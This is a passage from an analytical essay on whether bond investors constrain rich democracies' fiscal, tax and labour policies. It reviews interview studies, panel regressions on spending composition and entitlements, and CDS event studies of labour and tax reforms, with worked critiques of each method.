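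Mosley's 2003 book, *Global Capital and National Governments*, also drew on surveys of fund managers. A survey can fix the problem of changing bases by asking everyone the same question, so that investors who are indifferent to a policy have to say so rather than just not mention it. It doesn't narrow the gap between what investors say and what they trade on, and may even widen it, because they can tick "important" beside ten policies without choosing among them. Questions that force a choice work better. A researcher could describe two governments that have the same deficit and inflation but different labour laws, and ask what extra yield, if any, the investor would want from one of them. The average answer would measure breadth directly, in basis points.

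### Later interviews

The larger interview studies since then have mostly concerned poorer borrowers. In *Financialization and Government Borrowing Capacity in Emerging Markets*, Hardie used interviews with 126 financial market actors to explain why some governments run into a debt crisis at half the level of debt that others sustain. He compared Brazil, Lebanon and Turkey and attributed the difference mainly to who holds the bonds. He argues that a government cannot borrow as much when its investors can trade risk more easily.

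Mosley's table averages over different kinds of investors. Those who plan to hold a bond to maturity and those who may sell it next week can name the same indicators but differ in how quickly and strongly they react to them. A list of what investors watch is evidence of how many indicators constrain a government, but the strength of the constraint also depends on who the investors are. A government may have some influence over that, for example by selling more of its debt to domestic savers.

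In *The Political Economy of Emerging Market Sovereign Bonds*, Natalya Naqvi, a political economist at the London School of Economics, draws on more than 41 interviews and two and a half months of observation among people working in the government-bond market in Hong Kong. Watching people work is one of the few ways to check what they say they do. She found that conditions outside the borrowing country, such as international interest rates and market sentiment, influenced where investors put their money more than the country's own policies and performance did.

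Naqvi (2018), in *Manias, panics and crashes in emerging markets*, adds that investors who pay attention to a country's fundamentals can still badly misjudge them. An investor who says he watches the deficit may be reacting to an impression of it that improves when market sentiment is good. If so, a government that cuts its deficit to please him may get no reward. Her evidence comes from emerging markets after the 2008 crisis, and investors may well judge Germany or Canada more accurately because the data are better and they know the countries well. But her results show a limit of any interview about which policies matter, because an investor can rank the deficit above labour law and still give both much less weight than American interest rates.

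### What investors write in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have surveyed government-bond investors with Mosley's questions in 2025 or 2026. This gap is serious because rich countries' debts are much larger than in 1997 and investors have since seen a euro-area government default. The notes that investment firms publish for clients are a poor substitute. Each note gives only one firm's view and may be partly marketing. Firms also write about whatever has just changed, so a note may omit things the firm watches constantly.

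Still, some of these notes fit the older answers. In July 2025 Lombard Odier, a Swiss bank and asset manager, described debt sustainability as a renewed concern. It listed worsening debt-to-GDP ratios, fiscal deficits, and central banks' large holdings of government bonds among the causes, and also mentioned worries about the growing supply of government debt. These are economy-wide financial figures, and none depends on whether a government spends its money on pensions or roads. But an investor who worries about debt sustainability is closer to thinking about default than most of Mosley's investors were. If that worry spreads, her cost argument implies that investors will start to look at more policies, including in rich countries.

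A May 2026 note from TwentyFour, a fixed-income manager whose commentary Vontobel publishes, fits the older answers less well. Only 1 of the 18 investors who raised the subject with Mosley thought it mattered who governs. TwentyFour, however, attributed that month's rise in British government bond yields to a "UK political crisis premium", as Prime Minister Keir Starmer was about to face a contest for the Labour Party leadership.

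On 2 June, TwentyFour also wrote that the conflict in Iran had led investors to expect central banks to raise interest rates instead of cutting them, which would push up short-term yields in many countries at once. Some of the British increase may therefore have had nothing to do with Starmer. To learn whether the rest reflected anything beyond expected borrowing, someone would have to ask the fund managers whether it would disappear if every candidate credibly promised to keep to the same deficit.

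## What government borrowing costs respond to across countries

Interviews record what investors believe about their own trading. Researchers can compare those beliefs with the yields investors actually accepted, usually by running a panel regression. A panel is a table with one row for each country in each month or year. Every row lists the yield next to inflation, the deficit and whatever else the researcher thinks might matter. A computer then finds the values of *b* that make this equation fit best across all the rows:

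yield = country constant + period constant + *b*₁ × inflation + *b*₂ × deficit + … + remainder

The country constant removes the effect of a country's lasting features, such as the dollar's special position in world finance. The period constant removes whatever moves every yield at once. When a study includes both, which not all do, its estimate compares each country with its own past and with other countries at the same time. Suppose Swedish inflation rises two percentage points above its usual level while inflation elsewhere stays normal, and the Swedish yield rises half a percentage point relative to the others. That suggests a *b*₁ of 0.25, and the published estimate is in effect an average over hundreds of such cases.

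If investors in rich democracies watch only the headline indicators, inflation and the deficit should clearly predict government borrowing costs. Adding a measure of how the government taxes, or what it spends the money on, should not improve the prediction.

### Mosley's estimates for 1981–1995

Mosley ran this test on 15 rich democracies, using 2,384 monthly observations from 1981 to 1995. Yields were 23 basis points higher for each extra percentage point of inflation, and 5 basis points higher when the deficit was larger by 1% of GDP. They were 20 basis points higher under a cabinet made up entirely of left parties than under one without any, the same difference as for a deficit larger by 4% of GDP.

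The inflation figure is lower than one might expect, since an investor who thought an extra point of inflation would last for the life of the bond would want about 100 basis points more yield. Either investors expected most of the rise to fade, or other variables in the equation had already picked up part of the effect. The deficit figure is small. A government with debt of 100% of GDP that ran a deficit three points larger would pay 15 basis points more in interest, or 0.15% of GDP a year once it had refinanced all its debt.

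As the thesis predicts, most measures of spending and taxation had no reliable effect on yields. Mosley could not distinguish the estimates from zero for transfers (pensions, benefits and other payments to households), health spending or most measures of tax structure. The exceptions were government consumption, which is the cost of running public services, and public investment in things like roads and buildings. Yields were 45 basis points higher when government consumption was one standard deviation higher, and 50 basis points lower when public investment was one standard deviation higher.

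These figures are effects per standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, so they need converting to points of GDP before one can compare them with the deficit's effect. Consumption would have a smaller effect per point of GDP than the deficit only if its standard deviation were above nine points of GDP, and for investment the threshold is ten. Neither is plausible, since the standard deviation of government consumption is 2.8 points in the 12 rich countries studied by Pallan (2022), in *Sovereign Spreads and Corporate Taxation*, and that of public investment is about one point in the 31 studied by Peppel-Srebrny (2017), in *Government borrowing cost and budget deficits*. If Mosley's countries varied as much, an extra point of GDP spent on consumption raised borrowing costs by about 16 basis points and an extra point spent on investment lowered them by about 50, compared with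 a rise of 5 for an extra point on the deficit.

This weakens the claim that the constraint is narrow. Of two governments with the same inflation and deficit, the one that spent more on its payroll and less on railways seems to have paid noticeably more to borrow. Mosley's own verdict on the constraint was "not quite so narrow, and not quite so strong". Much of the thesis still holds, because transfers are the largest part of most welfare states and carried no visible penalty.

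### How far to trust the monthly figures

Governments report most budget items once a year, so Mosley interpolated the annual figures to get monthly ones. The value for March 1990 may therefore depend partly on a deficit that nobody knew until 1991. The 2,384 months in the sample also amount to only about 200 country-years. If twelve months contain only one year's worth of information about the budget, a calculation that treats each month as independent makes the margin of error too narrow by a factor of up to √12, or about 3.5. Researchers can correct the margin of error, but this doesn't add information to the sample. The inflation estimate is less affected because most statistical offices publish inflation every month.

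Mosley also estimated the effects of the spending and tax measures one at a time. Governments that spend a lot on their own staff often differ from others in several ways, and a regression with only one spending measure attributes the effects of all those differences to that measure. The 16 and 50 basis points may therefore partly measure the same effect, so their sum isn't a reliable estimate of how much borrowing costs rise when a government moves money from investment to consumption.

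Testing many measures separately also produces false positives. If a dozen measures had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least two would look significant at the usual 5% level is about 12%. That is low enough to take the results seriously but not to rely on them alone. The strongest support comes from later work that found something similar in different data. Pallan included government consumption only as a control, and in two of her three main regressions, an extra percentage point of GDP in government consumption was associated with a spread 16 or 17 basis points higher. In the third, the estimate was 6 basis points and unreliable. About half of her countries are emerging markets, so her results only partly support a finding about rich countries.

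### Borrowing to invest and borrowing to consume

Germany cut its budget deficit from 3.2% of GDP in 2009 to 0.1% in 2013. Peppel-Srebrny points out that the government's net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) fell by 3.6% of national income over the same years, because its roads and buildings lost value faster than it replaced them.

Peppel-Srebrny, an economist at Oxford, wanted to know whether investors see past the headline figure. Her panel covers 31 advanced economies from 1990 to 2014, with 572 annual observations, so she did not have to interpolate anything. She began with the usual regression, in which a deficit is a deficit whatever caused it. One more point of GDP on the deficit (before interest payments) went with only 2.6 basis points on the ten-year yield. She then split the deficit into its parts:

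deficit = current spending + investment − revenue

The data clearly reject the hypothesis that investors care only about the total, under which a point of GDP would have the same effect in any spending category and the opposite effect in revenue. In her preferred version, a point of borrowed current spending, which includes social benefits and public employees' pay, raised borrowing costs by 4 basis points. A point of borrowed investment lowered them by 26, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 38.

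The table gives the main versions of her estimates in basis points per point of GDP. The last two columns combine her coefficients, so they have no margins of error of their own.

| Version | More current spending, borrowed | More investment, borrowed | Money moved from current spending to investment, same deficit | More current spending, paid for by taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | +4 | −26 | −30 | +6 |
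| Years before 2008 only | +7 | −20 | −26 | +1 |
| Previous year's budget figures | +8 | −18 | −25 | +8 |
| Instruments | +11 | −22 | −33 | +10 |
| Governments' own forecasts | +9 | −20 | −29 | −1 |
| Preferred version, plus public debt | +2 | −14 | −15 | +2 |

The column for shifting money within the budget without changing the deficit comes closest to a direct test of whether the budget's composition affects borrowing costs, and the result is negative in every row.

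When Peppel-Srebrny replaced actual deficits with the ones governments forecast for three or four years ahead, the estimated effect on borrowing costs of each percentage point of GDP rose from 2.6 basis points to 13. Someone holding a ten-year bond has good reason to care more about a lasting deficit than about this year's, which may only reflect a recession. Regressions on current deficits, including Mosley's, may therefore understate how much investors care about deficits. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, though, because the forecasts cover only EU members and provide only 170 observations.

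Inflation had a slightly negative coefficient in most of these regressions, but this doesn't mean that investors like inflation. Peppel-Srebrny also controlled for the short-term interest rate, which central banks raise when inflation rises, so that rate already included most of the extra interest investors demand for inflation. For the same reason, her budget estimates leave out any effect that works through the central bank's current interest rate.

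### Do investors reward investment, or do troubled governments cut it?

High yields could cause low public investment, which would produce the regression pattern that Peppel-Srebrny found even if investors ignored investment figures. A government whose borrowing costs have just jumped needs savings quickly, and postponing a railway is easier than cutting pensions.

She tried several ways around this. The simplest was to relate this year's yield to last year's budget, since a minister can't cut last year's investment in response to this year's borrowing costs. A more elaborate method used instruments, which are variables that predict the budget but that this year's yield can't have affected. Her instruments were the values of each budget item in the previous two years. She predicted this year's investment from those values, then related yields only to the predicted part.

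Both methods handle a sudden rise in yields better than lasting distrust. If investors already doubted a government in 2010, the government may have cut investment that year, and the same doubts may have kept its yield high in 2011. Investment in 2010 would then predict the 2011 yield without having influenced it. Peppel-Srebrny's instruments passed a standard statistical check, but the check mainly shows that the instruments give similar results, which can also happen when they share a flaw.

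Budget forecasts help with this problem because a government's plan for three or four years ahead depends less on the present state of the economy than this year's budget does. EU governments submit these plans to the European Commission every year. Here too, higher investment was associated with lower yields, and higher current spending with higher yields. But a government that investors already distrust may also plan to invest less, so the forecasts weaken the alternative explanation but do not rule it out.

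The years before 2008 are probably the best evidence that investors do more than punish governments in trouble, since few rich countries had trouble borrowing then. Each percentage point of GDP in government investment still lowered borrowing costs by 20 basis points. The estimate barely changed when Peppel-Srebrny dropped euro-area countries for 1998–2007, when their yields converged for reasons unrelated to each government's investment.

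The size of the effect is harder to believe than its sign. If a point of GDP on borrowed investment lowered the yield by 26 basis points, a government with debt of 100% of GDP would eventually save 0.26% of GDP a year in interest, and so recover about a quarter of the cost of the investment, before counting its other benefits. The estimated effect was 56 basis points in the euro area and 14 elsewhere, which suggests that the euro crisis inflated the average.

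Peppel-Srebrny interprets the result as a sign that investors expect public investment to raise growth or otherwise earn a return. But when she added forecasts of growth and inflation for the next one to five years, they had no effect of their own and did not change her results. If investors rewarded investment because they expected growth over the next few years, the growth forecasts should have accounted for part of the effect. The growth may come more than five years out, or the forecasts may be poor. Investment may also be a sign that a government plans well in other ways.

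When Peppel-Srebrny adds public debt to the equation, the effect of current spending falls from 4 basis points to under 2, which she could not distinguish from zero. The effect of investment halves but stays reliable. She warns that this version is technically invalid, because debt ratios drift over time in a way that yields do not. Still, part of the apparent effect of current spending on yields may reflect the debt that earlier spending left behind.

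### Welfare spending

The last column of the table shows how yields respond to tax-financed current spending, which a left-wing government might use to expand the welfare state. The evidence is inconsistent. In the preferred version, each point of GDP of such spending adds 6 basis points to the yield, because the spending raises yields and the extra revenue does not lower them. In the years before 2008 and in the forecasts, the effects of spending and revenue roughly cancel out. Even the 6 basis point effect would be unlikely to deter such a government, since expanding tax-financed spending by five points of GDP, a very large change, would add 30 basis points to the yield.

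Peppel-Srebrny combined pensions and public-sector pay, so these figures cannot show whether investors mind pensions more than pay. Mosley separated transfers, such as pensions, from government consumption, which includes pay, and found an effect only for consumption. Much of public health care counts as consumption, yet her separate measure of health spending had no reliable effect. If consumption does raise yields, the effect may come from other parts of it, such as civil servants' pay, or the health estimate may have been too imprecise to show an effect.

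*Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, a conference paper by Barta, Baccaro and Johnston (2022), looks directly at welfare spending in 23 rich countries from 1980 to 2017. They expected its effect on borrowing costs to depend on the country's currency arrangements. A government with a floating currency can let it fall in a slump, which helps exports. A member of a monetary union cannot, so they expected investors worried about default to look harder at its commitments, particularly entitlements such as pensions and unemployment benefits, which the government must keep paying in bad years.

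Running the same regression on 19 overlapping 20-year windows, from 1980–1999 to 1998–2017, shows when investors' worries shifted from inflation to default. In the early windows, a percentage point of inflation added about 50 basis points to government borrowing costs under floating exchange rates, about 70 under fixed ones, and nothing inside the monetary union. Debt and entitlements had no reliable effect under any of these arrangements.

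Barta and colleagues had expected investors to treat social spending and entitlements in countries with floating currencies as early signs of inflation, because generous benefits can push up wages. They found no such effect, which counts in Mosley's favour because they had predicted the opposite. Total social spending had no reliable effect under floating rates in any of the 19 windows.

Inside the monetary union, higher debt and entitlement spending were both associated with higher yields once the windows included the European debt crisis. The regression holds debt constant, so the entitlement effect is separate from any effect through debt. Under floating exchange rates, entitlements had an effect only in the windows around the 2008 financial crisis. The annual deficit, one of the two headline indicators, was rarely significant anywhere. Investors may treat debt as a better guide to solvency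 than a single year's borrowing.

Barta and colleagues call the entitlement penalty in the monetary union permanent, but their method can't establish that. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 years, and every window that ends in 2012 or later contains 2010, 2011 and 2012. A penalty that existed only in those three years could therefore show up in all of these later windows. The ratio of entitlement spending to GDP may also have moved for reasons unrelated to policy. If GDP falls by 10%, entitlement spending of 18% of GDP becomes 20% even if the amount spent stays the same, and yields tend to rise in the same slump. The regressions control for growth and unemployment, which reduces this problem.

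The entitlement result held without Belgium, Greece and Italy, which had the highest debts before the crisis, and also without Greece, Italy and Portugal, which had the lowest credit ratings. Both tests reasonably kept Ireland and Spain because they had low debts and top ratings before the crisis, but their yields rose sharply during it. The result therefore doesn't show that investors charged the Netherlands or Germany anything for their pensions.

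Of these distinctions, the one between investment and other spending has the best support, because two researchers found it using different data and methods. The evidence that government consumption raises yields is weaker. Transfers seem not to have raised yields for governments with their own currency outside the 2008 crisis, but they did for euro members, at least during the debt crisis. None of these studies compares individual welfare programmes, such as unemployment benefits and child allowances, so it is only a reasonable guess that investors are indifferent to the differences between them.

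### Taxes

Pallan asked whether investors care how governments raise revenue. She related the spreads of 13 emerging markets and 12 advanced economies from 1991 to 2017 to taxes on companies, personal income and consumption. For each tax, she separated the rate, the revenue and the base, which is the amount of income or spending taxed. She calculated the base by dividing revenue by the rate, so a country that collects 3% of GDP from a 25% corporate tax has a corporate tax base of 12% of GDP.

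Across all 25 countries, none of the three kinds of tax revenue had a reliable relationship with spreads. Tax rates did, but the estimates are implausible. A corporate tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with a spread almost one percentage point lower. This implies that a government that cut its rate from 35% to 25% would pay about ten percentage points more to borrow, yet rich countries cut their corporate tax rates considerably over these years without any such increase. When Pallan let the relationship differ between emerging and advanced economies, it shrank to about 5 basis points in advanced economies and was no longer reliable.

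Corporate tax revenue then became significant instead, with an extra percentage point of GDP going with a spread 44 basis points higher within advanced economies. But in her daily data, spreads in advanced economies fell when governments announced higher corporate tax rates, which suggests that the revenue result doesn't reflect a dislike of company taxes among bondholders. The revenue effect is also much smaller and unreliable when countries are compared with each other, without the country constants. Because the effect changes this much with the method, it is weak evidence for or against Mosley's finding of little reaction to tax structure.

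For emerging markets, Pallan concludes that a wider corporate tax base lowers spreads but a higher rate does not. She suggests that investors see a wider base as a sign of competent tax administration, and suspect that companies will avoid a higher rate by shifting profits abroad. The annual regressions support her conclusion less than she implies. The coefficient she relies on measures how much the tax base's effect differs between emerging and advanced economies. When that difference is added to the effect in advanced economies, widening the tax base by one percentage point of GDP lowers an emerging market's spread by about half a basis point, which is practically zero.

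Pallan's better evidence comes from looking at weaker borrowers separately and from daily prices. A wider tax base was associated with lower spreads in countries with a credit rating of 11 or below on a 21-point scale, and with higher spreads in countries rated above that. Spreads in emerging markets also fell on days when governments announced a wider base, though only five such countries had the necessary data. This fits the argument that investors study a policy when they think the borrower might default. However, Pallan held credit ratings constant in the annual regressions, and rating agencies consider tax policy, so she may have removed part of the effect she was testing for.

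### When central banks buy the bonds

After 2008 several central banks bought government bonds on a very large scale, which pushed yields down. Barta and colleagues accounted for this by giving each year its own constant. This removes any effect the purchases had on all countries equally, but not the effect of central banks buying more in some countries than in others.

Suppose one country has debt of 150% of GDP and another has 60%, and investors charge 2 basis points of yield for each percentage point of debt to GDP. The first country's yield should then be 180 basis points higher. If bond purchases lower the first country's yield by 100 basis points and the second's by 40, the gap shrinks to 120. A year constant cannot correct for this because it is the same for both countries, so a researcher would conclude that investors charge only about 1.3 basis points per point of debt.

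Purchases can also distort the estimate in the opposite direction. In its main programme from 2015, the European Central Bank bought bonds roughly in line with the size of each member's population and economy. Purchases worth 15% of GDP would take a quarter of the second country's bonds off the market but only a tenth of the first country's. If yields fall in proportion to the share removed, the gap between the two countries' yields widens, and the estimate overstates how much investors respond to debt. To correct for either distortion, a researcher needs data on how much of each government's debt the central bank bought.

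Peppel-Srebrny's data end before the European Central Bank's main bond-buying programme began in 2015, but after the American, British and Japanese purchases had started. Purchases would explain her result only if central banks had favoured governments that invested a lot, and they had no obvious reason to. Purchases could more easily explain why investors treat governments with floating currencies more lightly, which Barta and colleagues attribute to the freedom a flexible exchange rate gives those governments. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were buying government bonds from 2009, six years before the European Central Bank's main programme, and that alone could have made investors in America and Britain less worried about entitlements.

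Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway could help separate the two explanations. They had floating currencies throughout the 2010s, and their central banks did not buy government bonds on a large scale before 2020. If entitlement spending did not raise those four governments' borrowing costs in the 2010s, having a floating currency is the better explanation. If it did, the American and British governments may find welfare spending more expensive to finance as their central banks reduce their bond holdings.

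## How prices react to labour and tax reforms

Annual regressions can show that governments with a certain policy pay more to borrow, but not when investors formed their opinion of the policy or what else investors learned that year. Daily prices show the timing more precisely and leave less room for other news. If investors dislike a new labour law, the price of insuring the government's debt should rise when they hear about it, before the law has had time to affect jobs, growth or the budget.

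### Abnormal returns

An event study compares a price just after an announcement with an estimate of what it would have been without the announcement. Suppose a government's credit default swap (CDS) costs 100 basis points a year, and that over the previous 60 trading days its price rose by about 0.5% whenever American shares fell by 1%. On the day the government announces a labour reform, American shares fall by 2%, so a researcher would expect the CDS price to rise by 1%, but it rises by 4%. The 3% difference is the abnormal return for that day. A positive abnormal return on a CDS is bad news for the government.

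Investors may need several days to digest a reform, so researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window. If the abnormal return is 3% on the first day and −1%, +1%, 0% and −1% on the next four, the cumulative abnormal return is 2%. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the price normally moves. If daily abnormal returns are typically 2% in either direction, the total over five ordinary days will typically be 2% × √5, or about 4.5%, and it would have to exceed about twice that, or 9%, before a researcher could rule out chance. Averaging over many reforms lowers the threshold because unrelated news tends to cancel out. With 47 reforms, it falls to 9% ÷ √47, or about 1.3%.

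### The 47 reforms

Mosley and colleagues applied this method to daily CDS prices in 37 countries from 2004 to 2012. They expected no systematic reaction, because the three-equation model gives few clear predictions about supply-side reforms. They tracked policy with two indices from the Economist Intelligence Unit, one for labour markets and one for corporate tax, and studied the 47 most significant reforms. They called a reform pro-market if it favoured the owners of capital and anti-market if it disfavoured them.

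The published list describes 45 reforms, 17 pro-market and 28 anti-market. The pro-market reforms include a cut in Greece's corporate tax rate, and the anti-market ones include minimum wage increases in Brazil and France. Only 21 of the 45 took place in rich democracies, even counting South Korea, and eight of those were in France.

Across all 47 reforms, the average cumulative abnormal return was −0.4% after 5 days, zero after 10, 0.1% after 15 and 5% after 21. None of these figures was distinguishable from zero. Mosley and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the idea that bond investors compel governments to adopt particular labour and tax policies.

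### What the average could hide

The overall average is a weaker test than it looks because it combines reforms investors might like with reforms they might dislike. Suppose every pro-market reform lowered the CDS price by 18% over 15 days, and every anti-market reform raised it by 18%. With 17 pro-market and 28 anti-market reforms, the average would be a rise of only 4.4%. The 95% interval for the actual average runs from −4.6% to 4.8%, so it doesn't rule out reactions this large.

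When Mosley and colleagues used 60 days to estimate normal behaviour, 18 of the 47 individual reforms had a significant abnormal return over 15 days. Chance would produce about five. But the direction of the reactions did not match whether reforms were labelled pro-market or anti-market. CDS prices rose after two pro-market reforms and fell after three, and rose after six anti-market reforms and fell after seven. With 90 or 120 days of estimation, the number of significant reactions drops to 10 or 11. Some of these are probably false alarms, because CDS prices barely move on most days and occasionally jump by more than 10%, a pattern that standard tests handle badly. Investors may also have reacted to particular reforms for reasons the labels don't capture.

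Mosley and colleagues also estimated the effects of anti-market and pro-market reforms separately in a daily panel regression. Over 21 days, neither group had a reliable effect on CDS spreads. For anti-market reforms, the 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly 6% to a rise of roughly 10%, and for pro-market reforms it is about twice as wide. A 10% rise would add about 5 basis points in France, where spreads averaged 47 in these years, and about 23 in Portugal, where they averaged 233. In Peppel-Srebrny's main regression, an increase in the deficit of one percentage point of GDP added only 2.6 basis points to yields. The 47 reforms are therefore good evidence against a large average penalty in safe countries, but they can't show that investors care less about a labour law than about a slightly bigger deficit.

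### The exceptions

Anti-market changes to corporate tax had a significant effect in some versions of the analysis, but the direction varied. In the 5-day window, CDS prices fell by an extra 0.57% a day. In a 15-day version with only 17 countries, they rose by an extra 1.07% a day. The estimates for 10, 21 and 30 days were positive but unreliable. If investors had disliked these tax changes, prices should have risen in the first few days and stayed up. Other news is a likelier explanation, especially since two of the changes came in France in July and November 2011, when the euro crisis was already driving up the price of insuring French debt.

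Some of the labels are also debatable. One change labelled anti-market is to German corporate income tax in July 2007, the month the upper house approved a cut in the federal rate from 25% to 15%. Another is to Spanish corporate income tax in November 2006, when a new law cut the main rate from 35% to 30% in two steps. Both reforms also restricted deductions, which may explain the label, but many investors would have called them pro-market.

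Bondholders may also see a tax rise differently from shareholders. When France raised taxes on companies in 2011, the extra revenue went to the state, which had to repay the bonds. If bondholders welcomed the revenue from some tax rises but worried that others would hurt growth, their average reaction could be close to zero even though they paid attention to each one.

Pro-market reforms seem to have moved CDS prices more outside the financial crisis. Leaving out 2007–2010, Mosley and colleagues found that prices fell by an extra 1% a day in the 15-day window, or about 14% in total, and the estimate was statistically reliable. Eight of the ten remaining reforms date from 2004–2006, when insuring the debt of many governments cost very little. Greek CDS prices fell as low as 5 basis points in the sample. A 14% fall from that level is less than one basis point, so a reaction that is detectable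 in percentage terms can have almost no effect on what a government pays to borrow.

Pro-market reforms outside the OECD were also followed by a reliable fall, of about 7% over 15 days, but those within it were not. This roughly fits the idea that investors study policies only when default is a real possibility, but the evidence is thin. The fall outside the OECD comes from six reforms in China, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and the difference between the two groups was not itself reliable. The OECD group also includes Greece, which defaulted in 2012.

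### Reforms that investors saw coming

Mosley and colleagues classified 24 of the 45 listed reforms as expected and 20 as unexpected, and gave no classification for the Saudi one. As with elections, when investors expect a reform, most of the price reaction happens before it passes. An event study that starts on the day it passes would find only the rest, which would be hard to see in such noisy data.

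The choice of date can hide an effect completely, as de Jong found in *The effect of fiscal announcements on interest spreads* (2018). De Jong, an economist at the Dutch central bank, searched more than 10,000 Dutch news articles from September 2008 to December 2014 for news about budget cuts and tax rises. He identified 61 major events, such as a breakthrough or collapse in coalition talks, and scored each as good, bad or neutral for the budget. He then related each score to that day's change in the spread between Dutch and German ten-year bond yields.

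News that pointed to a smaller deficit lowered the spread by 1.2 to 1.7 basis points, depending on the control variables. The whole effect came from news during the negotiations. The spread did not reliably move on the six occasions when the parties reached a final agreement. If de Jong had looked only at those agreements, he would have concluded that investors ignored austerity packages worth about 8% of GDP. Mosley and colleagues may have missed reactions to some labour laws for the same reason.

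A final decision can also give investors new information. *EMU deepening and sovereign debt spreads*, published by SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, reports that spreads in the riskier euro-area countries fell by more than 4 basis points when EU governments took final decisions on closer economic integration. These governments often talk without deciding anything. They discussed a common deposit insurance scheme 16 times, for example, without reaching a decision. Investors therefore learn much more from an agreement than from another meeting.

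### What investors paid for austerity

The Dutch results also allow a rough estimate of how much the deficit affects the spread. De Jong recorded 30 major events that were good for the budget and 15 that were bad, a net 15 good events. At 1.2 to 1.7 basis points each, these lowered the spread by 18 to 26 basis points. The packages were worth 8% of GDP, so the effect was about 2 to 3 basis points per percentage point of GDP. This estimate is crude, since the scores ignore the size of each announcement, and some of the bad news concerned plans that never went ahead. Still, it is rather small and close to Peppel-Srebrny's 2.6, which came from a very different method.

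The effect was largest for seven-year bonds and absent for one-year bonds. Investors seem to have reassessed the Netherlands' long-run solvency rather than whether it had enough cash for the next year. This was a clear reaction to a headline indicator, even though the country kept a top credit rating from two of the three main agencies throughout the period.

Investors don't always reward austerity. De Jong cites research in which cuts raised spreads when a government was already in fiscal trouble or when the cuts seriously harmed growth. Another study he cites found that in Italy, announcements by Mario Monti's cabinet moved the spread significantly, but those by the Berlusconi and Letta cabinets did not. An announcement may matter only if investors believe the government will carry it out.

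No event study appears to have repeated the test of 47 reforms with reforms from 2025 or 2026. Several of the sharpest moves in rich countries' yields in 2025 followed announcements about borrowing. In March, a German plan to borrow far more set off the biggest jump in the country's bond yields since the fall of the Berlin Wall, although Germany had the lowest debt in the G7. The reaction was much larger than any de Jong found, but the plan was also much larger than the reforms de Jong studied.

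### Yields five years after a labour reform

Ebeke's (2017) IMF study, *Who Dares, Wins*, follows yields for years rather than days and seems to contradict Mosley and colleagues. It examines large cuts in employment protection in OECD countries between 1985 and 2015. The OECD scores each country from 0 to 6 on how strictly it protects regular employees from dismissal. Ebeke counted a fall in the score as a reform if it exceeded two standard deviations of the changes in the sample. He chose dismissal rules because changing them has no obvious direct effect on the budget. A government that is short of money may avoid reforms that cost money, such as new training schemes, so it would be harder to tell whether those reforms affected yields or yields affected the reforms.

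Ebeke used local projections, which are separate regressions for each year after the reform. Suppose a country's yield fell by 150 basis points, from 6% in the year before its reform to 4.5% three years after it. If yields fell by 60 basis points over the same years in countries that had similar growth, inflation, deficits and debt but did not reform, the estimated effect in year 3 is a fall of 90 basis points. Repeating this for years 0 to 5 gives the path of yields after a reform without assuming its shape. The table gives his estimates in basis points.

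| Years after the reform | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | +50 | −25 | −40 | −88 | −143 | −141 |
| Adjusted for the likelihood of reform | +34 | −164 | −126 | −94 | −214 | −244 |

In the basic version, the estimates are unreliable until year 3. The 95% interval for year 1 runs from a fall of 124 basis points to a rise of 74, which is too wide to show whether investors ignored the reforms at first.

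In the second row, Ebeke tries to correct for the fact that governments don't reform at random. He estimated how likely each country was to reform from its unemployment, existing job protection, union membership, banking crises, distance from the next election, and whether its finance minister had a degree in economics. Countries whose minister had one were less likely to reform. He then gave more weight to countries that reformed when they seemed unlikely to, and to those that seemed likely to reform but didn't. All the estimates in this row are statistically reliable, and the large fall comes in the first year after the reform. How quickly yields appear to respond therefore depends on the method.

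### Doubts about the size of the effect

A fall of 141 basis points would eventually save a government with debt of 100% of GDP about 1.4% of GDP a year, which is a large gain from making it easier to dismiss workers.

Some of Ebeke's estimates for smaller groups are even harder to believe. When governments with debt above 60% of GDP combined a reform with fiscal stimulus, yields were 351 basis points higher after two years and 434 lower after five. When they combined it with austerity, yields were 437 basis points lower after two years and 296 higher after five. The two-year figures fit the idea that investors in indebted countries care mainly about the budget, but if so, the later reversals are odd. Large reforms are rare, so each group probably contains only a few, and other events could easily have produced the swings.

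Spain shows how this might happen. It loosened its dismissal rules in 1994, and its ten-year yield fell from about 10% that year to under 5% in 1998, largely because inflation was falling and investors expected Spain to join the euro. Ebeke's regressions adjust for inflation at the time of the reform and remove the fall in yields that all countries shared, but not the extra fall in countries whose prospects of joining the euro improved later. He acknowledges that reforms may have coincided with other changes, including entry to the currency union, and that his adjustment can't fully separate their effects.

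The euro crisis poses a similar problem. Portugal and Spain weakened job protection again in 2011 and 2012, and in the summer of 2012 the European Central Bank promised to buy the bonds of troubled governments if necessary. Bergman, Hutchison and Jensen (2019), who studied CDS prices in Portugal, Ireland, Spain and Italy, found that this programme initially stabilized the markets for government and bank debt. In an annual regression, part of that recovery could easily look like an effect of the labour reforms.

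Ebeke found that yields fell reliably only where borrowing costs had been high before the reform. In those countries, yields were 265 basis points lower after five years. This fits the view that investors study labour law when they doubt a government's solvency, but Spain's run-up to joining the euro and the recovery from the euro crisis could also explain the result.

### Can both findings be right?

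Investors might not react to a labour reform in its first three weeks but could still lend to the government at a lower yield five years later. If easier dismissal encourages firms to hire, growth and tax revenue improve and the deficit shrinks. Investors would then accept a lower yield because these headline indicators had improved, even if they had never formed a view of the law itself.

Reforms probably do lower yields by raising GDP and improving public finances, but this effect seems too small to explain Ebeke's result. *The Macroeconomic and Socioeconomic Effects of Structural Reforms in Latin America*, which uses an IMF index of market-oriented reforms, estimates that large reforms raise GDP by more than 2% after five years. Suppose a rich country gained 2%, with tax revenue at 40% of GDP and no extra spending. Its deficit would shrink by 0.8% of GDP. At 13 basis points per percentage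 point, Peppel-Srebrny's higher estimate, that would lower the yield by about 10 basis points. With higher GDP and five years of smaller deficits, debt of 100% of GDP would also end up about 4 points lower. Even if each point of debt added 5 basis points to the yield, the total fall would be just over 30 basis points, less than a quarter of Ebeke's 141.

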